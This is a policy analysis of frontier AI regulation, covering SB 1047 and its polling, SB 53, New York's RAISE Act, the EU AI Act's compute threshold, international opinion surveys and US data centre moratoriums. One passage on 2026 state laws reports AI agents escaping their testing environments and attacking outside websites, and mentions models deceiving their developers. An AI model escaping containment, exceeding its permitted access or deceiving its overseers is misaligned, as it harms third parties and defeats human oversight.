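SB 1047 would have imposed a know-your-customer rule on cloud providers. The rule was broader than Biden's proposal because it covered Americans as well as foreigners, but narrower because it applied only when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The provider would have had to record who the customer was, how it paid and why it wanted the machines, then judge whether it meant to train a covered model. The provider would have had to keep these records and the customer's IP addresses for seven years and show them to the attorney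 general on request. A company could have given corporate contact details instead of naming an individual.

Under SB 1047, a developer could train a model of any size and release it without seeking approval, so the Assembly committee was right to insist that the bill was neither a licensing regime nor a ban on AI above a certain amount of compute. But the bill went well beyond reporting, because it prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would judge that risk first, and the attorney general could challenge the judgement in court. The early version also barred developers from beginning training if such a risk remained, but that provision was gone by June.

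### Five polls on one bill

AIPI polled Californians about the bill in July 2024, and the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* gives the questions and results. AIPI polled again in early August, when Anthropic was seeking amendments, and published the results in its *Poll*. Days later, the polling firm Bold Decision produced the numbers that the bill's opponents preferred. Rosenblatt (2024) presented them in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, a memo that does not name a client.

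Two more polls followed in September, while the bill was on Newsom's desk. Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, commissioned a national survey from YouGov and reported it in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). AIPI then wrote a poll with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher sceptical of AI regulation, and published it as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

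| Poll | Respondents | How the pollster described the bill | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July 9 | 1,000 Californians | Safety tests, and liability for catastrophic harm. Supporters fear cyberattacks and biological weapons. Opponents call this fear-mongering and expect red tape, departing companies and harm to small and open-source developers | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI, August 4–5 | 1,000 California voters | Main wording not in the announcement | 65% | 25% |
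| Bold Decision, August 9–12 | 1,005 likely California voters | A new agency would decide how companies can develop AI. Small startups could pay tens of millions in fines for not following "orders from state bureaucrats". Jobs and investment might leave. No argument in favour | 28% | 46% |
| YouGov, September 11–13 | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Wording not in the press release, which reports how many wanted Newsom to sign | 80% | Not given |
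| AIPI and Ball, September 13–14 | 1,018 likely California voters | Safety protocols, audits, a new state board and civil actions by the attorney general. Opponents fear centralised power and harm to open-source AI. Supporters fear cyberattacks and biological weapons | 62% | 25% |

Bold Decision's result is the outlier, and the poll's wording explains much of the difference. Respondents heard only arguments against the bill, right after hearing in another question that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs. The description was also misleading, because the bill would have applied to a startup only if it spent over $100 million training a model or used a very large amount of compute to fine-tune one. Even so, opposition fell short of a majority, and 26% were neutral.

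AIPI's July question was much fairer than one might expect from a campaign group, since it included several of the opponents' main complaints. The main change in its August poll was that fewer people were unsure. Support rose, but opposition rose by almost as much, so support's lead barely changed (39 points in July and 40 in August).

Some of the other August questions were less balanced. AIPI described Anthropic's approach as holding companies liable only after a catastrophe, and 17% chose it over enforcing safety standards beforehand. Few people would choose to wait for a catastrophe, so the result is weak evidence of how voters would have judged the amendments after hearing Anthropic's own case for them. On a more plainly worded question, 56% wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office to oversee developers, and 16% wanted to remove it. Lawmakers removed it and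 gave its work to an existing agency and a board.

YouGov's 80% is the highest figure but probably the least useful, because most respondents lived in other states and would not have borne any local costs. The co-sponsor's press release also cites an earlier David Binder Research poll that found 77% support among California voters, again without giving the question's wording.

AIPI's July survey is also one of the few with a question about a know-your-customer rule. Respondents supported making cloud companies "track who builds AI models and assess risks" by 59% to 11%, with 31% unsure. Republicans supported it by 49% to 17%. Overall support was lower than the 73% for emergency shutdown capabilities but higher than the 53% for the Frontier Model Division. The question's wording was broader than the bill, which covered only very large customers, so it may have made the rule sound more intrusive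 than it was. But the wording left out the requirement that providers keep records for seven years, and AIPI did not present the privacy objection to any respondents. The result shows little initial opposition to monitoring cloud customers, but not how many people would have changed their minds after hearing the case against it.

### What the joint poll settled

AIPI and Ball wrote their questions together after critics had complained about earlier polling on SB 1047. After hearing an objection drafted with a sceptic's help, voters backed the bill 62% to 25%, with majorities of Democrats (68%), independents (58%) and Republicans (53%) in favour. This makes it hard to argue that AIPI's earlier results depended on hiding the case against the bill.

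The result also makes it very unlikely that most Californians opposed SB 1047 in September 2024. It is less clear how firm the support was. When the pollsters gave a fuller set of objections, including that the state should focus on current harms and leave long-term risks to Washington, 54% agreed more with supporters and 28% with opponents. When they named prominent people and groups on each side, the split narrowed to 48% to 33%. These questions asked whose arguments people agreed with, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with the 62%. But the answers suggest that a long public campaign would have reduced the bill's lead, though probably not eliminated it.

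The poll also didn't measure what voters thought of a compute threshold. The main question referred to "large AI models" without mentioning 10^26 FLOP, $100 million or the checks on cloud customers. It offered a choice between this bill and no bill, so respondents who would have preferred a law that only required companies to publish information couldn't say so.

Asked separately who should regulate AI if Congress remained inactive, 47% of respondents wanted California to take the lead, while 34% thought only the federal government should act. Bold Decision had found that 51% thought AI policy was best handled federally and 25% by the states. Both results can be right, because many people would prefer a national law but would accept a state one meanwhile.

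### Open-source AI and the concentration of power

Some companies, most prominently Meta, publish their models' weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta, IBM and many startups, argued that SB 1047 would penalise this practice, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. A developer has little or no control over a model once other people have downloaded it, whereas a company that sells access to a model on its own servers can monitor customers and cut them off.

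This led to the fear that the bill would concentrate power. Many startups build on open models because they can't afford to train large ones. If Meta stopped publishing its best models because of the legal risk, those startups would have to buy access from a handful of companies, which would give more power to some of the large developers the bill targeted. Outside researchers would also lose the chance to inspect the models for flaws. Kevin McKinley, Meta's state policy manager, told the Los Angeles Times editorial board that the company shared Wiener's goals but worried about the effect on open-source innovation (Los Angeles Times, 2024).

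Wiener replied that the shutdown requirement applied only to copies the developer possessed, and that developers would not be liable for models that others had significantly fine-tuned. The sponsors added in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that a company could publish any model after testing it and reasonably concluding that it lacked highly hazardous capabilities.

These answers addressed the fear of a remote kill switch in downloaded models, and the $10 million exemption protected almost everyone who modified one. They were less reassuring to a company deciding whether to publish its weights, because the bill also required the original developer to take reasonable care over modified copies. The Assembly committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through so much later training. It noted OpenAI's claim that a model's behaviour begins to change after further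 training on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, whereas GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 13 trillion.

"Reasonable care" is a lower standard than a guarantee, but a cautious lawyer could still have advised against releasing the weights. Supporters could respond that the public needs such caution if a model can help someone build a weapon, because a company can't recall weights once they are public. The bill never took effect, so no one can know how much it would have discouraged open models.

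In the joint poll, 54% of voters worried more about malicious use of AI, and 31% worried more about power concentrating in Big Tech and closed-source models. Voters in the second group did not necessarily oppose SB 1047, since a person who fears Big Tech may well want the state to regulate it. Only 25% of the same sample opposed SB 1047, so at least 6% were more worried about concentrated power but did not oppose the bill.

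### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it did not consider whether a system made critical decisions, used sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting, and that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

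Governor Newsom was right that a model's size is an imperfect guide to its danger, but that is a much better reason to cover some smaller models than to cover none. His complaint that the bill applied strict standards to even basic functions is more persuasive. SB 1047 would have imposed expensive duties based only on compute and cost, so a harmless model above the threshold would have needed audits and a shutdown plan. Several of the largest AI developers had also fought the bill, and the veto message warned against curtailing innovation.

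Public opinion did not put much pressure on Newsom. In AIPI's July poll, 52% wanted him to sign SB 1047 and 14% wanted a veto, but 34% weren't sure. When AIPI asked respondents how a state representative's support for the bill would affect their vote, 47% said it would make no difference.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act kept

Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a better approach. In their June 2025 report, they agreed that size should not be the only criterion and recommended also considering risk evaluations and a model's effects once in use, according to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025). Wiener drew on the report for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

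SB 53 keeps the 10^26 FLOP threshold. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), includes any later fine-tuning by the developer in the count. The law drops the $100 million cost test, and most of the duties now fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from their internal use of their models. A smaller company that passes 10^26 FLOP must publish basic facts about its model and report serious incidents, but civil penalties apply only to the large developers.

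SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, as SB 1047 would have. It leaves out SB 1047's requirements for outside audits and a shutdown capability, its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, and its checks on cloud customers. An earlier draft would have required audits from 2030, but the final law does not include them.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* explains that the bill combined a 10^26 FLOP threshold with a $100 million threshold for total computing costs and required an annual independent audit. It also covered some distilled models if distillation cost at least $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*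 reports that the final version, which she signed on March 27, 2026, uses California's compute and revenue thresholds.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Financial test | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million for most duties | Revenue above $500 million for most duties |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours in some cases |
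| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Status | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

SB 53 kept SB 1047's size threshold but made the consequences of crossing it much milder, so Newsom's objection to size thresholds can't explain why SB 53 succeeded. The legislature had never been the main obstacle. California's Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 and SB 53 by 37 to 0, according to the two Assembly committee analyses. In the later analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and very light-touch.

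The change won over only part of the industry. Anthropic supported SB 53, but Meta, Google's parent company Alphabet and OpenAI lobbied against it and said they preferred federal rules, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). The leading developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly required them to continue. In his *SB 53 Signing Message* (2025), Newsom emphasised that the law fitted his experts' roadmap and could be aligned with any future federal standard.

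In EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, Hochul presented New York's revised RAISE Act as part of a "unified benchmark" with California. That framing made the law easier to defend against the complaint that every state would write its own rules. Eight days before she signed it, Trump had told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome.

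### The state laws in 2026

Even Governor Newsom, who had signed SB 53, soon considered it too weak. During 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their testing environments and attacked outside websites and companies. SB 53 generally requires a report only when an incident has caused death, injury or catastrophic harm, or when a model has deceived its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. In September, Newsom ordered officials to recommend changes, including outside evaluation and a kill switch. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that some of these changes had been in SB 1047, which he vetoed. He also signed two laws that year to register AI auditors and set standards for them, but neither requires developers to use an auditor.

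The resulting recommendations came out in November. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, they would require independent testing, shorten California's reporting deadline to 48 hours and let officials order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous model. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state could cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Such a limit is closer to a training cap than anything in SB 1047, though it would restrict a method of development rather than the total compute in a run. The proposals have no legal force unless legislators, who return on December 7, enact them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised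 to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

New York has opened a portal where large developers must register by January 1, 2027, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November, according to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois has gone further than California or New York. Its SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, requires independent safety audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

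Massachusetts considered similar rules in July 2026 as part of an economic development bill. The bill would require major developers to write safety frameworks and would create a commission to study further steps, such as outside audits. GBH, a Boston public broadcaster, reported that 75% of voters in a MassINC poll supported the regulations. Anthropic, one of the companies such a law would regulate, paid for the poll. The result suited its position, since it has long favoured stronger oversight than many of its competitors.

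Support was lower, averaging 56%, when the pollsters asked about nine specific measures, which included reporting urgent safety problems within 24 hours and penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Republicans were less favourable. Most voters also wanted Massachusetts to set its own standards instead of waiting for other states or the federal government.

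## The European Union's compute threshold and opinion outside the United States

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also uses training compute to identify the most powerful models. Its threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the California and New York laws. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the chips for a run of that size would cost about $7 million, falling below $1 million in five years if chips keep improving at their recent rate.

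### How the 10^25 FLOP threshold works

The Act has rules for all "general-purpose" AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and stricter rules for those that pose "systemic risk". The European Commission, the EU's executive, usually treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video, according to its *General FAQ*. Developers of these models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The rules cover any company that offers a model in the EU, including American and Chinese developers.

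A model falls under the stricter rules if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, as of July 2026 the law presumes a model has them once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, and the developer has to show otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, which partly answers Newsom's objection to SB 1047's size threshold.

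The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies usually know early because they set aside computing power when they plan a large run (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*). The notification includes the estimated compute and how the company calculated it (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*).

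A developer that disagrees with the classification can include its arguments in the notification, for example that inefficient training left its model much less capable than the leading ones. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the developer. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

The European Commission's *Article 52* page describes a separate process for reassessing models that the Commission designated itself. Their developers can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets, so the public would learn more than under Biden's proposed rule.

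Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. Publishing a model's weights can exempt a developer from some of the ordinary documentation requirements, but not if the model poses systemic risk.

Companies that fine-tune someone else's model take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. Companies that exceed the threshold only have to document their own changes.

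The Act goes well beyond requiring reports, because developers must also reduce the risks they find and regulators can order them to do more. But it doesn't cap compute or require developers to get approval before they train.

### What was in force by late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. The Commission's AI Office promised to be lenient for the first year with companies that had signed a voluntary code of practice but not yet fully carried it out. Since August 2, 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

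In July 2026 the EU adopted amendments to its AI law known as the AI Omnibus. They postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in hiring, credit and policing, to December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, to August 2028. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* notes that the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. The amendments also left the 10^25 threshold unchanged, though the Commission must adjust it when technical progress makes that necessary and can do so without a new law.

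The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29. One group concerned safety and security, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate details of their training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes these requests as a step before formal proceedings. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself.

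### The dispute over binding rules

The rules for general-purpose models were among the last parts of the Act that negotiators settled. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for these models, then usually called "foundation models", and proposed codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI, and they feared that rules on the models themselves would hold back European developers, such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The European Parliament insisted on binding duties, and the compromise that December kept them, with the strictest reserved for models that pose systemic risk.

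The same argument came up again after the Act became law. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025), from a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, describes how France and Germany pushed for a more pro-business approach, and how the Trump administration and large technology companies applied heavy pressure. An industry association warned that premature regulation would stifle innovation and keep out new competitors. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the code of practice, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

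Most of these objections concerned competitiveness, and the low threshold makes them more serious than they would be at 10^26 FLOP. A company that can spend $7 million on a training run isn't necessarily large, and it may find the testing and security duties much harder to afford than OpenAI or Google would.

Other critics objected to using compute as the measure. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) reports that more efficient training, distillation and reinforcement learning (training by reward) were undermining compute as a test of systemic risk. Judging each model on qualitative criteria instead would take more work, and the Commission already lacked resources. The Act presumes that models above the threshold pose systemic risk, but it lets developers contest this and lets the Commission designate smaller models. This is a reasonable response, although it works only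 if the Commission has enough experts to judge the arguments.

Opponents of the threshold seldom raised civil liberties, and arguments about rights came mainly from supporters of regulation. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, and AlgoSoc complains that the Commission has largely dropped its earlier emphasis on these rights in its newer, innovation-led strategy.

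### American support for EU-style rules

On December 13, 2023, days after negotiators agreed on the Act, AIPI polled 1,222 Americans about it. After hearing about its tiers of rules and its testing requirements for "foundational" models, 48% supported passing it and 13% opposed it. 64% said the US needed similar testing requirements for powerful models.

The 13% is probably the more informative figure, since it suggests that few Americans disliked the idea when they first heard of it. AIPI's summary of the question about American rules includes an argument in favour, "prioritizing safety over speed", but no argument about cost or competition and no mention of a compute threshold. In the same poll, 75% said the government should restrict what companies can do when training AI models, which could mean anything from a compulsory test to a training cap.

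### A conjoint experiment in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) provide much better evidence on what people want from AI rules. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare, after reading a short, balanced account of the benefits and risks.

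The proposals varied at random in purpose (protecting people from AI harms or strengthening innovation), author (governments or technology firms) and scope (national or international). The experiment did not test a compute threshold, a reporting duty or a training cap, and people who want safety rules for police software don't necessarily want limits on how companies train models.

Respondents chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but by only about three percentage points each. These figures are pooled across countries, and results differed greatly between them.

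| Country | Average agreement that AI needs regulation (1 to 7) | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | 5.59 | No clear preference | Governments | National |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |
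| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety, strongly | Governments | No clear preference |

The preference for international rules was absent in China and the United States. This matters for any proposed worldwide training cap because those two countries dominate AI development. Elsewhere, the preference was strongest for warfare, where one country's choices most obviously endanger others.

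Left-right ideology made almost no difference to people's choices. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or expected it to harm them personally, favoured safety more strongly. Support for safety rules could therefore rise or fall quickly with people's experience of AI.

It is less certain how firmly people held these preferences. Respondents picked the first proposal 56% of the time, so a proposal's position on the screen mattered about as much as its purpose. The random design stops this order effect from biasing the results, but the effect suggests that respondents often had little preference between the proposals. About 39% of respondents failed a rather demanding attention check. Their inattention probably weakened the measured effects a little, since preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

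The most popular combination was safety rules that governments write and apply internationally, which Lundgren and Tallberg compare to the EU's AI Act. The least popular was innovation rules that firms write and apply nationally, which they compare to the American approach. The comparison fairly describes broad priorities, but it can't show that people would like the Act's details, such as its threshold, or accept their costs.

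The experiment also found that professionals and managers with high incomes and high education preferred safety over innovation by 8.5 points less than people with none of those advantages, and preferred governments over firms by 8.6 points more. Many lawmakers have similar backgrounds and may share these priorities, though these respondents weren't lawmakers themselves. Pollsters have surveyed lawmakers directly in Britain.

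### British and European polls on limits

Britons were much more evenly split when a poll made clear what they might lose by being cautious. *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, reported that 43% wanted AI to move responsibly at the expense of speed, while 39% wanted to move fast to stay at the frontier. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, by contrast, Britain had one of the strongest preferences for safety. Opinion may have changed in the seventeen months between the two surveys, but the wording probably explains some of the difference. Many people would be sorry to lose the benefit of "staying at the frontier", whereas the experiment offered "technological innovation" in general.

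Britain has since become less enthusiastic about AI. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that only 29% of Britons are excited by products that use it, eight points fewer than in 2025, and that 62% are nervous about them. The averages across 32 countries are 51% excited and 50% nervous. Nervousness makes people more open to limits, but these figures don't show which limits Britons would accept.

In April 2025, AlgoSoc surveyed 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States, using questions that came closer to the issue of AI development itself. In general, respondents did not want companies to be free to develop AI without government restrictions, and they wanted governments to decide when AI is safe. But they wanted regulation only for high-risk systems, and many were ambivalent. Those answers fit a high reporting threshold reasonably well. However,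 respondents were rating statements, a format that encourages people to agree, and none of the statements mentioned compute.

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey across 25 countries, more people trusted the EU to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China.

### Support for building more data centres

Views of data centres vary far more between countries than views of regulation. In 2026, the research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Americans Really Don’t Want New AI Data Centers, Poll Suggests* reports that 26% of Americans supported building more AI data centres, the lowest figure in any country polled, compared with about 30% in Britain, Germany and France, 65% in India and 74% in Nigeria. TechInformed's *U.S. citizens most opposed to data centers, poll finds* puts the three European figures at roughly a third.

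Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) calls heavy opposition "uniquely American", although support is only a few points higher in Western Europe. This is probably because Europeans who don't support construction are more often indifferent than hostile. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports that 63% of Americans would regard a data centre next door as bad news, while the share in European countries is a third to a half of that, or roughly 21% to 32%. A European government might therefore build data centres without much resistance, even though few voters are asking for them.

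Europeans may become less tolerant of data centres if electricity runs short. In AlgorithmWatch's *Summary of Data Centre Polling in Europe, October 2025* (2025), respondents consistently ranked public health first and data centres last for electricity in a shortage, and gave little weight to which customers would pay the most.

### Why richer countries are cooler

GZERO Media's *Welcome to the new digital divide* (2026) reports that in the Public First survey, Nigeria had the most favourable balance of opinion on AI's effect on society, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil, while the United States and Canada had the least favourable. Fear for jobs is one plausible reason for the difference. GZERO Media also cites a World Bank study which found that generative AI threatens to automate over 14% of jobs in advanced economies but only about 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries. People in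 poorer countries may also expect more from growth.

Public First found that Americans who think AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed to data centres, so the opposition isn't only about noise or water. About 37% of Trump voters wanted more data centres, compared with less than a quarter of Harris voters, and national wealth can't explain a divide within one country.

Singapore also does not fit the wealth explanation. It is one of the richest countries in the world, yet Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) lists it, along with other Southeast Asian countries, among the most optimistic about AI. What people expect AI to do for their own country probably matters more than income alone.

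Some of the gap may also come from who answers surveys. Only about 5% of Lundgren and Tallberg's Indian respondents had little education, so the researchers had to count some of them as many as 17 times to represent others like them. If Public First also recruited online, its figures for India and Nigeria may overrepresent educated city-dwellers who expect to gain from AI. A tendency to agree with survey statements could raise those figures further, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap, since Indians were the least inclined of the seven nationalities to agree that AI needs regulation.

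Canada most resembles the United States. In a recent survey, 68% of Canadians said they would oppose a large AI data centre near their home, and in 2026 Mississauga, the country's seventh-largest city, voted to pause new data centre construction.

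## State and local bans on new data centres

Pauses like Mississauga's are common in the United States, where more than 530 counties and municipalities have restricted or banned data centre construction, according to Heatmap Pro figures in TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). State governors began to impose pauses too in summer 2026. Many towns have put these measures to a vote, and pollsters have asked about them far more often than about compute thresholds.

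### How a moratorium works

A large data centre usually needs a suitably zoned site, environmental permits and a connection to the electricity grid, and a government can stop construction by withholding any one of them. Towns and counties mostly use zoning, while governors have relied on permits and grid connections because they can direct state agencies without a new law.

New York Governor Hochul signed the first statewide moratorium on July 14, 2026. It pauses state environmental permits for projects that would use more than 50 megawatts of electricity, with exceptions for hospitals, research centres and education, according to WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026). The state legislature had passed a stricter bill in June. Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026) reports that the bill applies to projects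 starting at 20 megawatts, exempts only public research and adds permanent rules, such as a separate electricity rate for data centres. Hochul has until the end of the year to sign the bill, veto it or ask for changes.

In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had supported data centres, told regulators on August 3 to stop approving them until they had audited every project waiting to join the main state grid. WTOP News' *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026) reports that the queue held more than 1,800 projects and 474 gigawatts of demand, over five times the grid's record peak. Developers could avoid the pause by generating their own power or by building outside that grid, in places such as El Paso. Fox 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers* (2026) reports that Abbott also halted state environmental permits on September 21, which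 made the pause harder to avoid.

Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, said in September that the state had no authority to impose a statewide moratorium, so she paused data centre projects on state-owned land, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Gov. Kotek pauses data centers on state land* (2026). KLCC's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026) reports that a month later she told regulators to stop issuing air and water pollution permits to new or expanding data centres. Most large data centres need these permits even on private land, so the order does most of what a statewide moratorium would do.

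| Measure | Sites covered | What the state withholds | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York executive order | Above 50 megawatts | Environmental permits | Up to one year from July 2026 |
| Texas, August directive | Data centres seeking to join the main state grid | Grid connections | Until regulators finish an audit, due by December 10 |
| Texas, September order | All data centre projects | Environmental permits | September 21 to November 17, 2026 |
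| Oregon, September order | Projects on state land | Leases, sales and land-use approvals | Until July 2027, unless the state acts sooner |
| Oregon, October directive | New or expanding data centres | Air and water pollution permits | Until July 2027 |

Local limits vary more. The most common kind on the November 2026 ballot was a cap on electricity demand, typically 25 megawatts, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other measures lasted only 180 days. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

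### Fewer buildings, but no limit on training

None of these measures restricts what the computers inside a building may do. If an H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, a 50-megawatt site could run about 36,000 of them. At 40% of their peak speed, they would complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 81 days. A developer could therefore stay within New York's size limit and still cross the compute threshold in the state's RAISE Act. A 20-megawatt site could complete the same run in about 200 days.

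New York's order would probably delay a 500-megawatt data centre proposed for Genesee County, even if its owner had no plans to train a model there.

A moratorium limits computing power only indirectly, by slowing growth in the number of machines. The effect so far looks small. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts that American data centres will add 121 gigawatts from 2027 to 2030, and estimates that a new Texas pause lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 gigawatts of that. If the pauses continued for another year, capacity at the end of 2029 would be about 170 gigawatts instead of 177. Most moratoriums affect only projects still awaiting approval, which make up 16% of the planned capacity that Rystad Energy expects developers to build.

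A 4% shortfall in machines would not necessarily make the largest training runs smaller, because a company can move some machines from serving customers to training.

### Polls on statewide pauses and bans

Four state polls in 2026 asked about measures of this kind. The figures come from Clukey's *Long Islanders support data center moratorium, poll reveals* (2026), KLCC's *Oregonians are extremely skeptical of data centers, new polling suggests*, WisBusiness's *Poll finds two-thirds of voters favor one-year ban on data center construction* (2026) and NHPR's *Roughly two-thirds of Vermonters support a statewide ban on large data centers*.

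| Poll | Respondents | Measure | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siena, June 17–23 | 1,120 New York voters | The legislature's one-year moratorium | 46% (good for the state) | 21% (bad for the state) |
| DHM Research, July 23–28 | 600 registered Oregon voters | Temporarily blocking new AI data centres | 66% | Not given |
| Marquette University, August | Registered voters, probably in Wisconsin | A one-year ban on building data centres | 67% | 33% |
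| Vermont Public, 2026 | Vermonters | A statewide ban on large data centres | 64% | 20% |

New Yorkers look much less enthusiastic than the others, but the answers the polls offered probably explain most of the gap. A third of Siena's respondents were in the middle, didn't know or refused to answer, whereas hardly anyone in the Marquette poll was undecided. Among New Yorkers who did take a side, 69% favoured the moratorium, close to Marquette's 67%. Many people seem to lean towards a pause when asked to choose, but would rather not commit. Siena's director, Don Levy, thought these undecided voters "could be wooed".

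Vermonters supported a ban about as strongly as voters elsewhere supported a pause, but they had no local jobs or tax revenue to give up because no developer had an active bid to build a large data centre in the state. The similar levels of support are therefore weak evidence that voters care little about how long a restriction lasts.

Support was much higher among Democrats (83% in the Marquette poll, 77% in Oregon and 78% in Vermont) than among Republicans (53%, 51% and 48%). The parties may be moving further apart. The share of Democrats in the Marquette poll who thought that data centres cost more than they were worth rose from 55% in October 2025 to 94% in August 2026, while the Republican share rose only from 53% to 64%. Marquette changed the wording after October, which may account for some of the increase but is unlikely to explain why Democrats' views shifted so much more than Republicans'.

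DHM Research's Oregon poll also asked about AI models. While 66% of respondents supported a moratorium, 89% wanted to require safety tests and state monitoring for the most powerful models. At least 23% therefore wanted these requirements but did not support the moratorium. At least 55% supported both, so most people who favoured a halt to construction did not see it as a substitute for supervising AI.

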